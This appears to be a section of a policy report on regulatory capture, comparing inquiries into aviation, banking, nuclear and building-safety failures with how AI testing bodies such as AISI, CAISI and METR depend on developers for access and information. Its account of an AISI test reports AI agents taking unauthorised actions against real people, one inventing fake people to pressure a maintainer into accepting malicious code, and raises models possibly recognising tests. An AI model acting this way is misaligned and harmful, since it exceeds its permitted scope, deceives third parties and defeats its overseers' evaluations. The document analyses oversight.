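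The survey also covers a single point in time, so it can't establish what caused what. A supervisor who is doing badly might begin to identify with the industry because he is thinking of going back to it. Veltrop and de Haan tried to address this by using differences in identification that came from supervisors' earlier years in the industry, since performance could not have caused those differences. That approach assumes those years affect performance only through identification, but they also bring expertise, which is why supervisory bodies hire such people.

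Veltrop and de Haan doubt that regularly rotating staff would help, because they say that identification with the industry does not depend on a supervisor's tenure. But their own regression gives tenure a positive and statistically significant coefficient of 0.14, so longer-serving supervisors identified slightly more with the industry. They may have become more attached over time, or those who felt attached may have stayed longer. Years at an agency are also a poor measure of familiarity with a firm, since someone might supervise one bank for ten years or ten banks for a year each. The inspection studies suggest that this difference matters.

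Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite came closer to linking attitudes to decisions. In *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992), they surveyed Australian nursing home inspectors and found that capture comprised three weakly related attitudes: identification with the industry, sympathy for homes' difficulties in meeting the standards, and a lack of toughness. An inspector could therefore identify with the industry and still be strict, or be reluctant to punish without ever having worked in it. According to Muehlenbachs and colleagues, the study found that inspectors who identified with the industry were more likely to give homes positive ratings for compliance.

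Those ratings, like the shorter lists of violations from restaurants and factories, could reflect either leniency or good judgement. Researchers would need a survey of inspectors' attitudes, a record of their decisions and an independent check of the same premises to tell which. The inspection studies lack a survey of attitudes, and the Dutch survey lacks a record of decisions and an independent check.

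Because the attitudes are only weakly linked, it is also risky to judge officials by how friendly they seem. An AI tester who eats lunch with a developer's engineers may still write a damning report about their model, while a colleague who avoids them may be lenient because she dislikes confrontation. Moving the first tester to another company would lose her knowledge and do nothing about the second tester's leniency.

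## Official inquiries in aviation, banking, nuclear power and building safety

An inquiry into a single failure can provide some of the evidence missing from surveys and inspection records. Investigators can read internal emails, question officials and compare what a company told its regulator with what it knew. Sometimes they can show that an official saw a fault and chose to let it pass, which a count of violations can't show.

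### The inspector who let Southwest keep flying

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, responded by ordering airlines to check the fuselages of older 737s regularly for cracks. On 14 March 2007 Southwest Airlines discovered that it had missed these checks on aircraft still in service, and the next day it told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline.

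FAA rules required Southwest to ground the aircraft and the inspector to make sure it did. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership* (2008), the inspector instead encouraged Southwest to use a voluntary disclosure programme, which would spare it any penalty. The 46 aircraft made another 1,451 flights over eight days, carrying about 145,000 passengers. When Southwest inspected them, it found cracks in five.

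The inspector general blamed an "overly collaborative relationship" between the FAA's local office and Southwest. The relationship was partly personal, because the airline's regulatory compliance manager had recently been an FAA inspector who reported directly to the principal inspector. He joined Southwest within two weeks of leaving the FAA and managed both its compliance with safety orders and its voluntary disclosures, so the principal inspector was receiving disclosures from his former subordinate.

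The principal inspector gave another reason for not grounding the planes. According to a timeline in the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's testimony to Congress, he admitted that he should have grounded them but said he had wanted to avoid a bad effect on the FAA. If that is true, he was protecting his own agency at least as much as his friends. But he may have given this reason because it was less embarrassing than admitting favouritism.

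Nobody was checking the FAA official's work, so he could accept a disclosure from Southwest and close the case without a manager reading it. FAA inspectors had not reviewed the airline's system for complying with safety orders since 1999 and had not done 21 key inspections for at least five years. Southwest broke four different orders eight times between December 2006 and the middle of 2008, yet the FAA kept accepting its promises to fix the problem. FAA managers had also launched a customer service initiative in 2003 that defined the agency's customers as the people and companies applying for its services, which in practice meant airlines and repair stations rather than passengers.

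One of the two inspectors who eventually blew the whistle had been raising concerns about Southwest since 2003. After he spoke up, someone made a vague, anonymous complaint about him. It was never substantiated, but the FAA took him off oversight work for five months. The principal inspector, who had admitted letting the flights continue, was only transferred to another office. FAA managers also moved an inspector with safety concerns about Northwest Airlines to desk duties after that airline complained, so this treatment of dissenters was not limited to the Texas office that was friendly with Southwest.

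The two whistleblowers worked with the same airline as their lenient superior and reached the opposite conclusion, so contact with a company does not inevitably make an inspector lenient. Under the FAA's procedures, their superior had the final decision, and they had nowhere reliable to take an objection.

The FAA agreed to require a manager's signature on disclosures and to check that airlines had fixed the underlying fault. It also agreed to a two-year ban on former inspectors representing an airline they had inspected, and the ban took effect in 2011. But it refused to rotate its supervising inspectors, saying that moving them every three years would disrupt families and cost $12 million a year for principal inspectors alone, or $129 million for all flight inspectors. The inspector general suggested the cheaper alternative of looking for overly close relationships during routine evaluations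 and reassigning only the inspectors who had formed them.

AVweb's *FAA Admits Lax Oversight Of Southwest Airlines* describes a later FAA report that confirmed a "cozy" relationship between senior agency leaders and Southwest's chief executive, and found that it interfered with oversight between 2018 and 2020. A Southwest spokesperson told FOX 7 Austin (*Whistleblower report finds FAA did not properly oversee Southwest Airlines*) that these were "years-old allegations" and that the airline's relationship with the FAA had been transparent and professional. If the FAA report is right, the closeness had moved above the level of the inspectors, so rotating them might not have prevented it.

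### What Boeing left out

Crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the Democratic majority's staff, blamed both Boeing and the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the report's five themes: production pressure, faulty design assumptions, a culture of concealment, conflicted representation, and Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight structure.

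"Conflicted representation" refers to delegation. Congress allows the FAA to authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. These employees answer to the FAA for that work, but the manufacturer pays them and controls their careers. An international panel that reviewed the 737 MAX certification in 2019 found that the responsible FAA office had about 45 people to oversee roughly 1,500 at Boeing.

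Boeing first designed the MCAS software to act gently and only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and gave it much more power over the tail, but the FAA group that decided on pilot training did not learn of the change. The group agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly and had judged the result catastrophic. The safety analysis was based on the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the session but did not tell the agency.

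Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group. One of them, Mark Forkner, whom a jury acquitted of fraud in 2022, had written to a colleague in 2016 that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". If he meant that he had only just found out about the change himself, the FAA was relying on a contact who believed what he first told it. Knowing that a company's representative is honest gives a regulator little protection if the company's engineers haven't told the representative everything.

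Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) highlighted the committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". The best-documented disputes concerned protection of the MAX's rudder cables and lightning protection on the larger 787, not the MCAS software. FAA specialists could hardly object to the most dangerous feature of that software when nobody had told them about it. The crashes are therefore mainly evidence of information capture, made worse by thin staffing. The overruling of experts shows that managers often took Boeing's side, but not whether they did so out of personal loyalty, pressure to meet a production schedule or honest engineering judgement.

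In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and forbids companies to interfere with those employees. Experts appointed under the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised this work, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation but did not remove them. In January of that year, a fuselage panel had blown out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing. American accident investigators later listed ineffective FAA surveillance among the contributing causes. The failure was in manufacturing, whereas the 2020 law had mostly addressed design.

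### Bank supervisors who saw the problem

Officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, usually had the information. In 2009 the president of its New York branch, which supervises many of the largest American banks, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor and former banker, to find out why supervisors had done so little before the financial crisis. Beim's confidential report, which became public in 2011, described excessive deference to banks and a fear of speaking up. One person told him that "within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in". Supervisors also wanted consensus, so each level of review tended to soften criticism.

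Beim's witness may have been describing pressure from colleagues more than from bankers, since three weeks is long enough for a new recruit to learn which opinions are welcome but too short for much friendship to develop.

The New York Fed then hired specialists who were supposed to be more assertive. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer whom it placed inside Goldman Sachs and fired after seven months. She had secretly recorded her meetings. ProPublica's *Carmen Segarra's secret recordings from inside New York Fed* reports that she concluded Goldman had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest and refused to withdraw the finding. A passage quoted by Boing Boing (2014) describes a tense 40-minute meeting, a week before her dismissal, in which her boss repeatedly tried to change her mind. Segarra said she would accept being overruled once she had submitted her findings. Her boss kept pressing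 her to change them first, which would have left no record of the disagreement.

The recordings also cover a deal in which Goldman took assets from the Spanish bank Santander, whose European regulators wanted it to hold more capital, according to WILL's *Former Fed Bank Examiner Says Secret Tapes Show Fed Leniency*. This American Life's *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra* reports that the senior Fed official stationed at Goldman called the deal "legal but shady". He clearly had not adopted Goldman's view of its own conduct. He and his team could criticize the bank in private and still find it hard to confront.

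Segarra's case is less certain than an inquiry's findings would be. She chose what to record, and journalists chose what to broadcast. Some colleagues found her abrasive, Goldman said her concerns were mistaken, and the New York Fed rejected the attack on its integrity. A judge dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether she was right. The tapes show that a supervisor pressed an examiner to drop a criticism of a bank, but they don't show why.

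The Fed asked its inspector general to examine whether staff felt able to disagree. The resulting report, *Opportunities Exist to Increase Employees' Willingness to Share Their Views* (Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General, 2016), found that staff could be made more willing to do so. American Banker's *Watchdog Finds 'Significant Variability' in Oversight Between Fed Banks* quotes the report's advice that the New York Fed do more to recognise employees who speak up. Congress's audit office later criticised the Fed for doing too little to prevent capture (American Banker, *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*). That same week another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, dropped a plan to move its examiners out of the offices of the banks they supervised. Its head said the plan wasn't practical.

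Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had 31 unresolved criticisms of the bank, about three times the number at similar banks. Yet they had rated the bank's management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021. As the bank's condition worsened in late 2022 and early 2023, they took more than seven months to draft an agreement requiring it to fix its faults, and the bank collapsed before they delivered the agreement.

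Some details in the review resemble Kwak's account of borrowed views. The bank failed its own tests of whether it could survive a rush of withdrawals. This breached a regulation and should have led to an order for immediate action, but both the bank and its supervisors described the shortfall as "operational". Because the bank had grown rapidly, a new supervisory team of about 20 people replaced the team of eight in 2021. Trust in the bank survived the change of staff, because the old satisfactory rating gave the new team the impression of a solid firm. Late that year the team found six basic weaknesses in how the bank managed its cash, but wondered whether it could reasonably lower a rating issued only in July.

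The review gives stronger evidence of political pressure and lack of resources. Staff said their leaders had pushed them to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. In 2021 they dropped a planned agreement with the bank about its computer systems because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020 while the bank was growing fast. The review found no unethical behaviour by supervisors. That doesn't rule out relational capture, but political pressure and lack of resources could explain the delay without it.

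Randal Quarles, the Trump appointee who had led supervision during those years, said the review offered no evidence that changed expectations had impeded work on SVB, according to Smith, Masters and colleagues. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that supervisors had focused on processes instead of material risks. Michelle Bowman, who now holds Quarles's old post, commissioned a new review from the consulting firm Starling and announced its first findings in September 2026. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) summarises them.

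| | Fed staff review, 2023 | Starling's preliminary findings, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What supervisors knew | They did not fully appreciate the bank's weaknesses as it grew | They knew, or should have known, by March 2022 |
| Why they were slow | Need for consensus, demand for ever more evidence, unclear authority, a less assertive policy | Risk aversion and unclear authority; examiners felt personally safer doing nothing |
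| Looser rules after 2018 | Impeded effective supervision | Did not cause the delays |
| Social media | Fuelled the withdrawals | No evidence that it triggered or accelerated them |
| Publication | Full report and many supervisory documents | Summary in a speech; the Fed did not release the full report |

Each review's conclusion about deregulation suited the official who had ordered it. Senators wrote in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that Starling appeared to be "deeply connected" to Quarles. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, noted that the first findings mostly reassessed three earlier government reviews. The two reviews do agree that examiners hesitated to act on what they saw and were unsure who had the authority to decide, and this shared finding is more valuable than either review's account of who was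 to blame.

Bowman has cut the Fed's supervision division by about 30%. In October 2026 she also reorganised bank supervision into five regions, each with one leader, as Berry (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*. Clearer authority might speed up decisions, but it would not help an examiner who expects to suffer for making a tough one. Senators have asked Bowman about reports that she pressured or removed examiners after bank executives complained to her, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, colleagues push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on troubling leadership*.

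### Fukushima and a regulator without its own experts

The Japanese parliament's commission on the Fukushima disaster blamed the relationship between regulators and industry more strongly than any of the American inquiries did. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The commission, chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, interviewed 1,167 people. It concluded in its 2012 report that the accident was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

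According to the commission, TEPCO and the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, the main regulator, had both known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all its electricity. The agency left the company to deal with the risk and did not insist on action. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a wave of 15.7 metres was possible, but it told the agency only four days before the disaster. Another official body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had decided in the early 1990s that plants did not need to prepare for a long loss of power, and then asked the electricity companies to draft the reasons.

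An official who asks a company to write the justification for its own exemption has stopped treating its evidence as the work of an interested party. Individual friendship does not obviously explain this, because Japanese civil servants commonly change posts every two or three years and have little time to grow attached to a company. The rotation also left them little time to learn nuclear engineering, so they depended on experts whom the companies kept for decades. The agency sat inside the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power, so an expensive safety order also went against its own ministry's policy. TEPCO feared that new requirements would interrupt its reactors' operation and help opponents who were suing to close them.

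Kurokawa added, in a preface to the English edition, that the causes lay in Japanese habits such as reluctance to question authority. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that blaming culture lets the people responsible escape accountability. His objection also applies to some claims of cultural capture. An inquiry that finds everyone shared a mindset should still identify who decided not to order the sea defences.

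Japan abolished its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency in September 2012 and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, separate from the industry ministry. The law restricted the authority's staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. Within five months the authority removed a senior official who had met alone with executives of Japan Atomic Power and given them a draft report on a possible active fault beneath their Tsuruga plant. In response, it tightened its rules on private meetings with companies.

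The authority's later review of the same plant was the clearest sign that it could resist the companies it regulated. It suspended the review after noticing that Japan Atomic Power had rewritten descriptions of drilling samples in its application. In November 2024 the authority refused to let the Tsuruga reactor restart, its first such refusal under the post-Fukushima rules. The old agency had seldom examined a company's evidence so closely, though a single refusal doesn't prove independence.

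### Fire tests arranged to pass at Grenfell

In June 2017, fire spread through the new cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick, found in its final report in September 2024 that manufacturers had deliberately manipulated fire tests and misled their customers. This is the closest precedent for an AI developer rigging a demonstration so that it passes.

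Celotex made most of the tower's foam insulation. To sell it for tall buildings, the company needed to pass a test in which technicians light a fire beneath a full-scale mock wall and measure how far the heat climbs. Its first attempt, in early 2014, failed. For the second, Celotex put fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards in the wall near the temperature sensors, and the wall passed. The Building Research Establishment, the former government laboratory that ran the test, did not mention the boards in its report. The inquiry concluded that the laboratory had been complicit.

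Kingspan, whose insulation made up a small part of the wall, passed a test in 2005 and then changed its product. The new version burned fiercely in a test in 2007, but the company kept using the 2005 result to sell it and didn't withdraw the old report until 2020. An AI developer would do something similar if it showed officials the results for one version of a model and released another.

Arconic made the cladding panels, which builders could rivet flat or fold into box shapes called cassettes. In tests in 2004, the cassettes burned much more violently than the riveted panels. In 2008 the British Board of Agrément, a private body whose certificates builders and inspectors widely trusted, certified both forms without having seen that result. The inquiry found that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger. Arconic denied misleading any certification body.

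Milgrom's skeptical buyer would have asked for every test on the cassettes and assumed the worst if none arrived. The Board of Agrément's contract with manufacturers entitled it to such information, and the inquiry criticised it for accommodating customers who didn't comply. The Board depended on manufacturers for its income, as did the Building Research Establishment, which the government had privatised in 1997. The Gujarat auditors, whose clients also chose and paid them, are the closest parallel in the earlier evidence. The inquiry judged that even the national body that accredits certifiers had relied too much on their candour.

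Deceit and commercial dependence together explain more here than personal warmth does. The manufacturers could easily mislead the certifiers because the certifiers disliked upsetting customers. Staff at the National House Building Council, a large private provider of building inspections, questioned Kingspan's evidence, but the inquiry found that the organisation did not follow through because it was too reluctant to offend the industry. Political pressure also contributed. The inquiry found that enthusiasm for deregulation so dominated the responsible ministry that officials delayed or ignored matters of life and death.

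Parliament created a Building Safety Regulator under a 2022 law. The inquiry recommended going further and creating a single construction regulator that would certify products itself, receive each product's full testing history and publish the results behind every certificate. In 2025 the government accepted a single regulator but declined to let it test and certify products, because it would then have to police its own work. The recommendation to require a full testing history matters most for AI. It would have exposed Kingspan's 2007 test fire and the tests of Arconic's cassettes, whoever ran them. It might not have exposed Celotex's boards, because the laboratory's report left them out and someone independent had to inspect the test wall to find them.

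### The disasters that didn't happen

Governments hold inquiries after things go wrong, so these cases cannot show how often closeness does harm. Suppose inspectors are friendly with 80 of every 100 firms, and those firms have disasters at the same rate as the rest. Inquiries would find a friendly relationship in about four of every five disasters, even though friendliness had made no difference. To learn anything about its effect, a researcher would also need to know how common it is among firms that had no disaster, and no inquiry discussed here tried to count that.

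Friendly contact that prevents an accident usually leaves no public record. If a plant manager tells an inspector about a corroded pipe and the company replaces it, no inquiry follows. Even the Southwest case includes some evidence that such contact helps. The FAA had not reviewed the airline's compliance system for eight years and might never have found the missed crack checks, but Southwest told its FAA inspector about them within a day. The disclosure programme worked as intended until the inspector failed to ground the planes.

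Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The Federal Reserve (2023) acknowledged this in the preface to its Silicon Valley Bank review, adding that its staff had less than seven weeks and might have reached other conclusions with more time. The bank's supervisors were watching many problems in 2022, and investigators concentrated on the ones that later caused it to fail. Witnesses may also blame a vague culture or a former boss rather than their own decisions.

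A regulator could collect better evidence by recording doubtful decisions before it knows how they turn out. After Starling's findings, the Fed said examination teams must send its supervision leaders a monthly report of any matter on which they were unsure whether to act. If the Fed later checks what happened at every bank in these reports, including those that stayed healthy, it could learn how often examiners were right to hold back, and whether they were right less often at banks they knew well.

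## Where AI oversight bodies get their information

An AI institute that wanted to check its doubtful decisions in this way would first have to separate what its testers had found themselves from what a developer had told them. Outsiders need the same distinction. Relying on a developer for facts gives the developer a chance to influence officials, but proving capture would require showing that the officials' conclusions changed as a result.

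### What AISI learns from developers

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) lists what the institute's testers need from a company. They want the version of the model the public will use and one that tries to help with any request, and they want to be able to switch off safeguards and train the model further. They also want regular technical discussions with the company staff who know most about evaluating the model. In these discussions, staff describe what the model can do, how to bring out its abilities and which safeguards the company plans to use, and they share results from the company's own tests.

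Testers can produce their own evidence when they have an unrestricted model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. But when testers talk with the developers' engineers, they depend on the engineers to mention whatever matters, much as the FAA's training group depended on Boeing to tell it about MCAS.

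AISI uses a company's internal results to calibrate its own. If the two differ sharply, testers know to look for a mistake. But testers who already know the company's figure may stop once they have reproduced it, even if more effort would have shown the model to be more dangerous. They have no obvious stopping point, and AISI conceded that it was far from being able to claim it had found the upper limit of a model's abilities.

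The developer also influences how thorough the tests can be, since it decides when to hand over a model and when to release it. In AISI's 2024 plan, the quickest set of tests took one to two weeks, including the report, and the most thorough could take several weeks. AISI considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model to gain time, but said nobody had settled how similar the proxy would have to be. If the released model were more capable, AISI would be relying on tests of an earlier version, as Kingspan's customers relied on a fire test of an older product.

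Before it receives a model, AISI writes down its methods and drafts its report, including the kinds of headline statements it expects to make. This should make the report harder to soften, because a manager who later wanted gentler wording would have to depart from a text that colleagues had already approved. The safeguard is incomplete, because testers still choose their final prompts and settings after they get access, and outsiders could compare the final report with the original draft only if AISI published that draft.

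AISI has built some of its own tools, including Inspect, a testing framework that Cavanaugh and Camilleri say several other national institutes use. But AISI based one test of whether models would sabotage safety work on Petri, an open-source framework released by Anthropic. AISI extended Petri to imitate a coding agent at work inside an AI company. One risk is that testers who start with a developer's framework will look for the kinds of misbehaviour its designers had in mind. This is more likely than Anthropic having hidden a bias in the framework, which would be hard to do in code that anyone can inspect.

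### What AISI publishes and what it has found

In February 2024 the trade association techUK (2024) told its members that AISI would publish selected results and withhold proprietary or security-sensitive material. AISI would also keep the details of its methods confidential, so that nobody could tailor a model to its tests. AISI aims to report its findings to developers first, before they release a model.

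Sharing a finding with the company before publishing it is sensible when the finding is a way to defeat a safeguard, since publishing it before the company has fixed the problem would help attackers. It also gives the company time to dispute a conclusion before it becomes public. The UK government says AISI's findings feed into its day-to-day engagement with AI companies, so the institute probably has much of its influence through private conversations. When AISI doesn't publish a result, outsiders can't tell whether it was dull, dangerous to reveal or embarrassing to a company.

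AISI has become more willing to name companies. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that when AISI published its first results in 2024, it declined to say which companies' models it had tested. In April 2026 it published an evaluation of a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos, and found that it was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated network attack. Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. If closer relations had made AISI more protective of developers, we would expect it to have become less willing to name them.

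The best evidence of AISI's candour is its *Incident Report* on a test that went wrong. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Testers had been giving AI agents a hacking challenge, which they ran 122 times with seven models. The report says that in ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer, who refused to approve it.

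AISI named Anthropic and OpenAI, and criticised itself for deliberately leaving internet access open, not monitoring the test live, and setting up some tasks so badly that the agent treated going beyond them as the only way to succeed. It also stressed that it had switched off the models' filters against hacking and that the public could not buy the models in that form. These caveats help the companies, but they are relevant and AISI published a technical report alongside them, so they aren't good evidence of leniency.

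AISI could switch off the filters because it was what it calls a "trusted testing partner". Its good relationship with the developers therefore helped it discover something that embarrassed them. A tester without that relationship might have seen only the filtered models and learned less about how they behave unfiltered.

AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they had recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A captured institute would be expected to defer to the company on this sort of question, because the company knows much more about the training and outsiders can't easily check.

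AISI's tests have also found faults that developers had missed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science department's annual report, say that AISI's pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the American centre had also found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which together could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day.

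These discoveries are better evidence of the institutes' competence than of their independence. OpenAI had good reason to want to know about a flaw that it could fix in a day. A finding that delayed a profitable release for months would be a harder test of their independence, because the company would have a strong reason to argue and officials would have to decide how far to press the company.

### Who kept new models from Britain?

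On 8 July 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release (eWEEK, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). But on 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reports that this was the first time anyone had kept a major model from the institute before launch.

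The White House's request for a US review of new AI models before the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them came to light on 24 September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared new models with partners. Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly called the request the second blow to AISI in a month. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision.

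Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 about a month after AISI described Mythos 5 inventing people to deceive a software maintainer. The timing could suggest that Anthropic was punishing AISI.

However, the evidence points more strongly to the US government. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and that the company was working with the government to extend access to foreign partners. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, even though AISI had just named one of OpenAI's models too. The American official also told Politico that reviewing new models first "has been our policy". AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra seems to conflict with that policy, unless American testers had already finished testing the model.

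Washington began tightening its control in June, when it temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, cutting off foreign users. It lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 in July. CNBC then reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the latest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. But a White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases.

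A developer might withhold a model to avoid criticism, while a government might do so to protect a military advantage or to bargain with an ally. AISI loses the same information either way. But if the US government was the obstacle in September, friendlier relations with Anthropic's engineers would not have helped AISI much. A British law requiring tests might not have helped either, because it could keep an untested model off the British market but could not make the US government let Anthropic hand the model over.

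The British government did not publicly criticise Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said only that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra. This could have been deference to a company that Britain needed, or equally ordinary diplomacy towards a company caught between two governments. The statement was about access, so it does not show that AISI softened its view of any model.

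Outside observers drew different lessons. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wrote that a British AI strategy relying on AISI for more than another two years would be "unserious". Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access, by supporting British testing firms and doing more of its own research. AISI would then lose less if a company shut it out. But the proposal would not give AISI another way to learn about a dangerous model before release, and AISI could come to depend on the testing firms it supported.

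### The American centre and the White House

CAISI, the US testing centre, also gets its access by agreement. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. By that summer, it had a formal way to access most of the leading American models.

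An earlier arrangement also gave developers control over their results. The centre had chosen Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, as an outside evaluator. Scale AI advertised that developers could have it test their models and then decide whether to share the results with the government. Officials could not treat a developer's silence as bad news, the way Milgrom's buyer treats a seller's, unless they knew which developers had taken the tests.

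The public learns even less than officials do. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, a new director of the centre was hired and fired within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. In November the head of its parent institute was still acting as its director.

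Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The arrangement the former officials described creates an opportunity for interference, but they did not identify any finding that had been changed.

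Political control and industry influence can overlap, but they don't always favour the same outcome. An administration that wants light regulation might suppress an unwelcome test result even if the developer never asked it to. It can also act against a developer's commercial interests, as the White House presumably did in June when it cut off Anthropic's foreign customers. A developer could gain or lose from a White House decision regardless of how many friends it has at CAISI.

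The restrictions on Anthropic's models would make a useful case study. To find out whether the government lifted them on Fable 5 because it trusted Anthropic too readily, a researcher would need to know what information officials used. They might have relied on CAISSI's tests, Anthropic's description of its safeguards, or intelligence about foreign users. Relying on Anthropic's description would show dependence on the company, though the description could still have been correct. If officials relied on CAISSI's tests, the researcher would need to see them, and the halt in publication makes that harder.

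The voluntary testing framework that the White House settled on in August presents the same difficulty. CBS News found that it was still unpublished on 10 September. President Trump then asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the Associated Press noted in November that his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. People outside government cannot notice that a result is missing unless they know which tests a developer has promised to run.

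### An outside review built on the company's figures

Third-party evaluators also depend on developers for information. METR (2026), an American non-profit, assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, which included the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own, for which Anthropic gave it ten business days of access with the model's reasoning visible.

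METR wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit. METR approved the final version, which appeared in Anthropic's report on the model. Anthropic did not pay for the work, so METR did not have the financial motive that corrupted the Gujarat auditors. But METR might still have wanted to stay on good terms with Anthropic to get access to the next model.

METR disclosed all this at the top of its summary, so readers can treat the assessment as an expert opinion on the company's evidence, with some independent checks. The disclosure would be more useful if METR also published its first draft, because readers could then see whether Anthropic had corrected an error, removed a trade secret or weakened a criticism.

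Few organisations can do this work, so the same ones repeatedly deal with each other. AISI said it intended to ask METR for an independent review of its July incident. METR would then be judging an AISI test in which Anthropic's model had behaved worst, while relying on Anthropic for access to new models. That doesn't make METR's judgement unreliable, but a reviewer with no such connection would be more convincing, if AISI could find one with the necessary expertise.

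### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers, but developers had special access while the rules were being drafted. Independent experts wrote a code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, but the Commission also invited the model developers to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting.

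Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in April 2025 that private workshops gave AI developers privileged access to the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission said the code was mainly addressed to developers, and promised to share minutes of the workshops with the other participants. Its reasoning is partly fair, since drafters need to know whether a company can carry out a proposed test. But a company can also use a private workshop to claim that a test is impractical when it is only expensive, and participants who read the minutes later have less chance to respond.

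The workshops show unequal access, and the drafts offer some evidence about influence. In the third draft, for example, the experts stopped requiring developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination and listed it as optional instead. That suited developers, but the experts may also have thought that other parts of the AI Act already dealt with discrimination. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the final code, but Meta refused, which suggests that developers did not get everything they wanted.

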